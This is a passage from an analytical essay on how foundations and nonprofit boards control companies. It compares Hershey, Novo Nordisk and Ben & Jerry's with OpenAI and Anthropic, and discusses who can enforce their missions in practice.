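Eldar and Ørberg may also overstate Microsoft's role. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) blames "superstakeholders", meaning people and companies that the business can't easily replace and that have a large stake in its future profits. Microsoft was one, but so were the employees, many of whom held equity and expected to sell some of it at a valuation of about $86 billion. Microsoft's offer would have meant little if only a few dozen employees had been willing to accept it, and their threat to leave was much more credible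 because they could go to Microsoft together. A foundation that kept out every outside investor but paid its staff in shares would still have part of this problem.

None of the older companies seems to have faced anything similar:

| Company | Does the business have its own mission? | Outside investors | What others could take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | No | Many | Little; its own sales pay for its research |
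| Hershey | No | Many | Little; it owns its brands and factories |
| Bosch | No | Mainly the founder's family | Little; its own business finances it |
| Mozilla | Yes | None | Google's search payments |
| DNV | Yes | None | Customers' fees |
| Lloyd's Register | Partly | None | Customers' fees |
| OpenAI in 2023 | Yes | Microsoft and others | Capital, computing power and nearly all the staff |

Mozilla is the closest comparison, but Google holds no shares in it and has never offered to hire nine-tenths of its employees. Novo Nordisk's scientists could leave too, but they could not take its patents or factories with them. Its foundation could therefore turn down merger proposals in the 1990s and 2000s without fearing that departing staff would quickly leave it with nothing to control.

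### The investors' version

Fried and Reiter are concerned for investors, whereas Eldar and Ørberg worry that investors will defeat the mission. Fried and Reiter use the term "guardians" for the self-appointed people who protect a company's mission, and think they may do too much as well as too little. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000.

To complete the purchase, Unilever accepted a board on which nine of the eleven seats went to independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors were responsible for the company's social mission and brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations. For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements mostly private.

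In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in what it called occupied Palestinian territory and would not renew its Israeli distributor's licence. Israeli law barred the distributor from serving customers in one place and refusing them in another. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell their holdings in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever settled with the distributor by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names, in both Israel and the disputed areas. The independent directors had hurt their investor and brought about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Fried and Reiter say the same of OpenAI, where Altman stayed and several of the researchers most concerned about safety eventually left to start competing companies.

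Fried and Reiter are right that a mission can cost investors money, but the evidence from Ben & Jerry's is weaker than they suggest. They report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the Ben & Jerry's announcement. But Unilever also warned that week that rising costs would reduce its profit margins, so it is hard to know how much of the fall was due to the announcement. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

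More importantly, the guardians lost. Unilever kept the product on sale and moved Ben & Jerry's into a separate ice cream company in 2025. The new parent imposed a term limit that removed the chair and two other directors, and the rest of the independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. They are challenging the changes in court. Someone who cared about the mission would more naturally conclude that these guardians had too little power, though an investor might conclude that guardians are dangerous. The Ben & Jerry's guardians never controlled the money or the staff. OpenAI's board had legal control of both, but this turned out to give it little power in practice.

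Fried and Reiter agree with Eldar and Ørberg that Novo Nordisk and Hershey are poor guides to OpenAI. The Hershey trustees have a duty to raise money for a school, and the directors they appoint must put shareholders first. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do that on questions of safety.

Fried and Reiter also claim that only three companies have ever combined outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) repeated the count when Anthropic filed confidentially for its share offering. But Eldar and Ørberg's list includes some plausible additions. At Triodos Bank in the Netherlands, which lends to environmental and social projects, a foundation holds all the voting shares while investors hold certificates without votes. Better Society Capital, a British firm that invests in charities and social enterprises,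 has large banks among its shareholders but limits them to 5% of the votes, and it can pay out at most half its profits. Fried and Reiter could reply that these missions conflict less sharply with profit. Both companies still resemble Anthropic more than Hershey does, though neither has had to raise nearly as much money as Anthropic.

### Does purpose reach the business?

Other scholars reject the idea that Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg exist simply to fund charity. Colin Mayer of Oxford University sees enterprise foundations as an example of "problem-solving capitalism", in which companies make money by dealing with society's problems. Hwang and Lund argue in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) that shareholder control isn't the only way to discipline managers. A shared purpose can motivate employees and give them and the company's business partners a reason to cooperate. *A New Theory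 of Purposeful Enterprise* (Lund and Hwang, 2025) therefore groups Novo Nordisk, Ikea and Carlsberg with Anthropic, OpenAI and most hospitals and universities.

If they are right, the older companies are better precedents than Eldar and Ørberg allow. But OpenAI doesn't fit this theory well. Its employees had joined an organisation with an unusually ambitious purpose, yet when its board appealed to that purpose, nearly all of them sided with Altman. Some may have sincerely believed that he served the mission better than the board did, in which case sharing a purpose didn't settle who was right about it.

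Eldar and Ørberg reply that a charitable owner reassures donors rather than customers, since customers can judge a bookcase or a beer for themselves. They also see little sign that these companies treat people better. In anonymous employee reviews on the website Glassdoor, which are weak evidence either way, Ikea scored 3.8 out of five and the American retailer Target 3.6, while Carlsberg scored 3.7 and its competitor Heineken 4.3.

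Schröder and Thomsen have better data. Their *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), a companion to their work on profits, compares the ESG scores of foundation-owned companies with those of similar companies. These scores rate environmental, social and governance matters, such as carbon emissions, treatment of staff and board make-up. The main sample had 69 companies. *Response*, Eldar and Ørberg's reply to the study, gives the average score as about 57 for foundation-owned companies and 47 for the others. The world's highest-scoring companies get more than 75.

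A ten-point gap is some evidence that foundation-owned companies behave more responsibly. But ratings firms rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a company can raise its score by writing better policies and reports. The firms also disagree with one another. In 2022, Florian Berg and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.54 between six firms' scores for the same companies. Eldar and Ørberg add that strong companies may be better at everything, including responsible conduct, and that such conduct is often just prudent for an owner that plans to keep the company for decades.

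For an AI lab, the larger problem is that a company can get a high ESG score without giving up much profit. The scores don't measure whether it would hold back its most valuable product if that product might be dangerous. Schröder and Thomsen's result should make us less cynical about Novo Nordisk, but it doesn't show what a foundation would do if it faced that choice.

Eldar and Ørberg, writing before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring took effect, note that it appears to move the company towards the income-generating category. The restructuring removed the limits on investors' profits, made the nonprofit a large shareholder, and directed more of the nonprofit's attention to funding good causes such as disease research. Fried and Reiter still class the company as socially oriented, because its legal mission remains and its directors must put that mission first on safety. This describes the directors'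 duties correctly, but the foundation now has a growing grant programme and valuable shares to fund it. If Eldar and Ørberg are right, Novo Nordisk is becoming a better guide to OpenAI's future, but only because OpenAI's foundation is moving away from the job its founders gave it.

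## The case that control lasts only when outsiders can enforce it

Directors who choose their own successors can neglect a foundation's purpose, or sell its company, without losing their seats. On this reading of the precedents, nonprofit control lasts only where someone outside the foundation can take its directors to court. Hershey is the best test of this idea, because outsiders have intervened there repeatedly and it isn't obvious that they helped the school much.

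### The town that stopped a sale

In 1909, Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine, who had no children, founded a boarding school for orphan boys in the Pennsylvania town he was building around his chocolate factory. In 1918 he gave the school's trust nearly everything he owned, including company stock worth $60 million. The deed reserved the money for the school but did not require the trustees to keep the company.

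*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) recounts day by day what happened when the Hershey trustees tried to sell their controlling stake in the company. By 2002 Hershey shares made up 57% of the trust's assets. Enron's collapse had shown the danger of keeping too much money in one company, and the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, which supervises the state's charities, had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify. On July 25 the Wall Street Journal revealed their plan to sell.

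Residents started a "Derail the Sale" campaign, with a rally and yard signs, and the school's alumni asked the attorney general, Mike Fisher, to remove the trust's leaders. Fisher, who was running for governor that autumn, came out against the sale, and so did his opponent.

On August 12 Fisher asked the local court to require its approval for any sale, and later that month he asked for an order halting the sale process. He argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that injures the public. The trustees answered that the public benefits when a charity achieves its own purpose, in this case running a school. A former chief executive of Hershey testified that a buyer would cut jobs and might close the main factory. The judge issued a temporary injunction on September 4, mainly because of the likely harm to employees and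 the town.

Bids still arrived, including one from Wrigley, the chewing-gum company, which offered $12.5 billion and promised to keep the local factories open. On September 17, after ten hours of argument, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every offer. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his house. In November, a week after losing the election, Fisher announced that ten of the seventeen trustees would step down.

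Pennsylvania also changed its law that month. Trustees of a charity must now consider how their investment decisions affect a community that depends on a business they hold. Before selling control of a listed company that the founder gave them, they must notify the attorney general and the company's employees in the state. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must show by clear and convincing evidence that the sale is necessary to keep the company viable and protect the trust from serious loss, or to avoid harm to the charity's purpose. A general wish for a safer portfolio would probably not be enough. The trust still controls Hershey partly because the state made that control very hard to give up.

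That did not guarantee the jobs. In 2007, while the trust still controlled it, the company announced layoffs, U.S. plant closures and a new factory in Mexico.

### The trustees' pay and conduct

In February 2011 Robert Reese, whom the trust company had just fired as president, accused board members of enriching themselves from the trust. His allegations included luxury hotel stays and free golf outings, CBS News reported in *Ex-Hershey Official Claims Charity Wrongdoing*. He later withdrew the allegations, but the attorney general's office kept investigating. It also looked into the trust's purchase of a golf course with school money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Pa. Asks 3 Board Members to Resign From Hershey Trust* (2016).

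The investigation ended in a 2013 settlement. Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees* describes limits on the trustees' pay and on how many related posts each could hold, but no penalties. The Hershey Trust Company said the attorney general had found no wrongdoing.

Three years later the state intervened again. The trustees had reportedly spent more than $3.6 million on lawyers to investigate whether two of them had traded on inside information, and whether a former chairman had broken the conflict-of-interest rules when his son got an internship with one of the trust's investment managers. The lawyers cleared everyone. A new agreement required five of the ten trustees to leave by the end of 2017. It also limits trustees to ten years of service, allows no more than three of them on the chocolate company's board at once, and requires that the attorney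 general get 30 days' notice of any new trustee (FOX43, 2016).

The agreement capped ordinary pay for trust company directors at $110,000 a year. Even this reformed figure was about eight times what the average Danish foundation director earned a decade earlier, according to Hansmann and Thomsen.

When the agreement was announced, Kathleen Kane, the attorney general responsible for supervising the trustees, was under indictment for leaking grand jury information and lying about it, and had lost her licence to practise law. Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School* explains that this is why the announcement came from "the office of" the attorney general. Kane was later convicted and resigned.

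Spotlight PA (2021) reported that the charity had built up about $1 billion in unspent income and that a member of its board was suing to see financial records. A court had recently let it spend some of the money on six preschools for 900 poor children.

### Scrutiny as the source of legitimacy

Peter Kurie, an anthropologist who grew up in Hershey and wrote a book about the trust, drew on this history to assess OpenAI in *From Chocolate to ChatGPT* (November 2025). He thinks a charity can use a large company for the public good, but only under relentless scrutiny from outside. In 2002 the state acted because workers, residents, alumni and former trustees protested. He argues that once people suspect a small group is running a charity for its own benefit, politics decides what happens instead of the board.

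Kurie sees the same weakness at OpenAI. Hershey's trustees tried to give up control of a company, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's directors might keep control and use it to serve the company's commercial interests. His example is the Foundation's first spending plan, worth $25 billion, part of which goes to protecting society against risks from advanced AI. OpenAI's own models create some of those risks, so the grants may do good and also make the company's products easier to sell.

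One advantage of nonprofit control is that state charity law lets an attorney general investigate a charity, demand changes and go to court over its purpose. An ordinary public benefit corporation has no such supervisor, and enforcement is mostly up to its shareholders. More than sixty Californian foundations, unions and nonprofits have formed a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI to keep state officials interested. The coalition can't compel action, but it can embarrass an elected official who fails to act.

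It would be a mistake to conclude from Hershey that more public pressure always means better enforcement, however.

### What the rescue cost the school

Klick and Sitkoff think Fisher protected local jobs at the expense of the children the trust was supposed to help. Their evidence is an event study, which estimates how much a piece of news moved a share price. They used the 100 trading days before the sale became public to estimate how Hershey's shares normally moved with the stock market. For each important date, they then took the actual change in Hershey's share price and subtracted the change they would expect from the market's movement that day. The difference is called the abnormal return.

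| Date in 2002 | News | Previous close | Close | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Planned sale becomes public | $62.50 | $78.30 | +25% |
| September 4 | Judge halts the sale | $75.60 | $72.51 | −4% |
| September 18 | Trustees have abandoned the sale | $73.81 | $65.00 | −12% |

Market-wide movement accounted for almost none of the first jump, leaving an abnormal return of 25.5%. Klick and Sitkoff multiplied this by the company's $10.7 billion market value and concluded that blocking the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. The trust owned 32% of the shares, so its portion of the loss was about $850 million, or $67,000 for every resident of Hershey.

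These figures are somewhat too high, because $10.7 billion was the company's value after the share price had jumped. A rise of $15.80 on roughly 137 million shares is about $2.2 billion. The trust's part of that, about $700 million, is still a very large sum for a charity to forgo.

In a study of one company, an ordinary swing in the share price can look like an effect of the news. To check for this, Klick and Sitkoff measured Hershey's abnormal returns on 600 randomly chosen days in the surrounding years. Compared with those days, the July and September 18 movements were still clearly unusual, but the fall on the day of the injunction was no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold.

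The meaning of the jump is less clear. Klick and Sitkoff treat it as a measure of how badly the trustees had supervised the company. But buyers often pay extra even for a well-run company if they can merge it with their own, and some of the savings come from laying people off. Part of the $2.2 billion may therefore have been money that shareholders would have gained and employees lost. Klick and Sitkoff reply that the trustees were giving up money whatever its source, and that their duty was to the school. This seems right as a matter of trust law. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* says a trustee could reasonably have voted either way on the sale, but still calls the attorney general's and courts' handling of the case outrageous.

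The Hershey trust's income had always exceeded the school's costs, and Klick and Sitkoff accept that another $850 million would not have changed the school's daily operation. The trust could have used the money to take more children, but it was not doing that with the money it already had. The school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963. The most damaging fact about the supervision of Hershey may be that the state moved within weeks to keep a factory in town, while nobody made the trustees educate more orphans. Voters in central Pennsylvania cared about the factory, while children from Ohio who might have been admitted did not know they had anything to lose.

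Others could not easily act for them either. In 2006 Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that the school's alumni association had no right to sue the trustees. That left enforcement to the attorney general, an elected official who has little reason to scrutinize a charity unless it is well known and an election is near. The Hershey episode shows that an enforcer can preserve a foundation's control of a company while doing little for the foundation's purpose. Klick and Sitkoff don't claim that every attorney general behaves this way, and one example couldn't show that.

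### Denmark's permanent supervisor

In Denmark, a government agency led by an unelected official supervises enterprise foundations. Lawmakers passed legislation in 1984, after a survey found that most of these foundations gave nothing away. The agency can demand information from a foundation, must approve changes to its charter, and can replace its board. It does not judge whether the foundation's business decisions are wise.

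This division of labour suits an income-generating company. Novo Nordisk's managers decide whether to build another factory, while the authority can check from the accounts whether the foundation is giving money to the causes in its charter, without having to assess the company's diabetes drugs.

The division would work less well for an AI lab, because releasing a powerful model is a business decision that may also matter more to the mission than any other. A supervisor that stayed out of business decisions would have to ignore the release. To review it, the supervisor would need to understand the model well enough to disagree with the people who built it.

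### Who can hold OpenAI to its mission

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its 2025 reorganisation, and they used this to obtain conditions covering the Foundation's powers to appoint directors and halt a release, and the directors' duty to put the mission first on safety matters. Any further major changes to the structure must also involve the attorneys general. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI".

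Bonta also obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. That is good for the state's economy and tax revenue but has no obvious connection to AI safety. Kurie reports that OpenAI had hinted it might leave if the state's supervision became too heavy. Attorneys general in other states evidently face some of the same temptations Fisher did, and a company also has some power over them if it can move, which was harder for Hershey because of its factory.

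The conditions did little to separate the two boards. Even with the second Foundation-only director that OpenAI promised, six of the Foundation board's eight members would also sit on the company's board. Pennsylvania allows Hershey three shared directors. Critics also point to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, where most directors do not sit on the drug company's board.

Both of those precedents have recently become a little more like OpenAI. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's chairman now also chairs the company, and the Hershey Trust Company's *Board of Directors* shows that Maria Kraus, who has chaired the trust company since 2024, has also chaired The Hershey Company since 2025. Sharing a chair is still very different from sharing nearly the whole board, as OpenAI's Foundation and company do. Besides the problem of managerial distance, overlap makes an outside enforcer's job harder, because the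 enforcer often depends on an insider to complain. At Hershey, complaints came from Reese, former trustees and a sitting member who went to court. At OpenAI, a Foundation director who thought the company had neglected safety would usually be complaining about a decision made by a board they also sat on.

Donors might sue instead. Traditionally only the attorney general could sue to enforce a charitable trust, but by Klick and Sitkoff's count almost half the states, including California, now let a donor sue as well. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts. His claim went to trial, but in May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. The verdict is therefore little evidence of whether OpenAI kept its promises.

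Musk also owns a competing AI company, which would have gained from a ruling that crippled OpenAI. Donors have a stronger motive to sue than most attorneys general, but not necessarily a better one.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust

Fried (2026) complains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* that the directors who guard the two companies' missions don't answer to investors. Someone who cares about the mission might worry that, at Anthropic, they don't answer to anyone else either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, not an ordinary charity, so it is doubtful how much authority an attorney general has over it. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the trust, even though it is meant to keep their financial interests in check.

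Delaware's law on public benefit corporations also lets shareholders sue if directors fail to balance profit against the stated public benefit. Together, they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,000 shares would be enough. Going public has therefore made it much easier for a small group of safety-minded investors to bring a case. Winning would be hard, because a duty to balance several interests leaves directors a great deal of discretion.

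In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) examines whether these structures change what companies do by comparing the conduct of Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary for-profit company, with that of OpenAI and Anthropic. She concludes that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. AI is so expensive that they have to keep investors happy. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

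This is a useful warning against inferring a company's behaviour from its legal form. But three companies are a small sample, and they compete for the same customers and staff, which would make them behave alike even if their structures had some effect. The effect of a trust that prevented one disastrous decision in ten years would also be hard to detect by comparing ordinary conduct. Lévesque expects stock-market listings to weaken the missions further, though her announcement of the report, *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), adds that listed companies face stricter disclosure rules and more shareholder activism, which outsiders can use to hold them to their commitments.

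### Why a school is easier to enforce than humanity

In 1999 Hershey's trustees asked permission to spend $25 million a year on a research and teaching institute. The court refused because it found that the Hersheys mainly wanted to care for as many children as the income would allow. The judge could decide this from the deed and the trustees' proposal. Although the trust's purpose was this specific, the same judge halted the 2002 sale for the sake of the town.

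OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Kurie observes that this is broad enough to justify almost any decision. Suppose the Foundation approves a risky model that might speed up medical research. One expert could testify that the release betrayed humanity, and another that more people would have died if it had been delayed. In 2023 OpenAI's directors and employees disagreed about whether destroying the company could serve the mission, and no court could have settled the disagreement by reading the charter.

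Fisher had to stretch the meaning of Hershey's deed to argue that the trust existed for the public. OpenAI's named beneficiary is already the public, so an attorney general could present almost any popular demand, from lower prices to local jobs, as enforcement of the mission. A vague purpose therefore makes justified intervention harder and also makes it easier for officials to intervene for the wrong reasons.

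The 2025 conditions avoid some of this problem because they are specific. A court can count the directors who sit on both boards and establish whether the safety committee was able to halt a release. It would find it much harder to decide whether the committee should have halted it.

### Proposed remedies

Eldar and Ørberg want the law to let foundations own income-generating companies fairly freely, but to put stronger safeguards on socially oriented ones. They think a foundation's independence from investors in the company matters more than its independence from its donors and founders, which lawmakers have traditionally worried about.

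Such a rule about investors would be an improvement, since a director with shares in the company has an obvious reason to be lenient with it. But the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 were not beholden to Microsoft, and they still could not keep him out. At OpenAI today, the rule would not cover directors who own no shares but sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company. Lawmakers would also need to limit that overlap, as Pennsylvania did.

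Eldar and Ørberg also propose that someone certify and monitor the social impact of socially oriented companies. This is easiest when an inspector can count what the mission calls for, such as how many former prisoners a bakery employs. A certifier of AI labs would need agreed standards for dangerous models and access to models before release. It would also need income that didn't depend on pleasing the labs. Ship inspectors already face this problem, because the customers whose ships they inspect also pay them.

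Public supervision could supply that income. Klick and Sitkoff list several alternatives to the attorneys general, including a larger role for the tax authorities and an independent federal agency modelled on the one that regulates the stock market. They support such reforms only tentatively, noting that charities might capture such an agency and that England's experience with its Charity Commission has not been entirely happy. A federal agency would at least be less tempted than Fisher was to protect one town's jobs. But to do more for an AI lab's mission than Denmark's authority could, it would need staff who can evaluate a model and the legal power to overrule a foundation that wants to release it.
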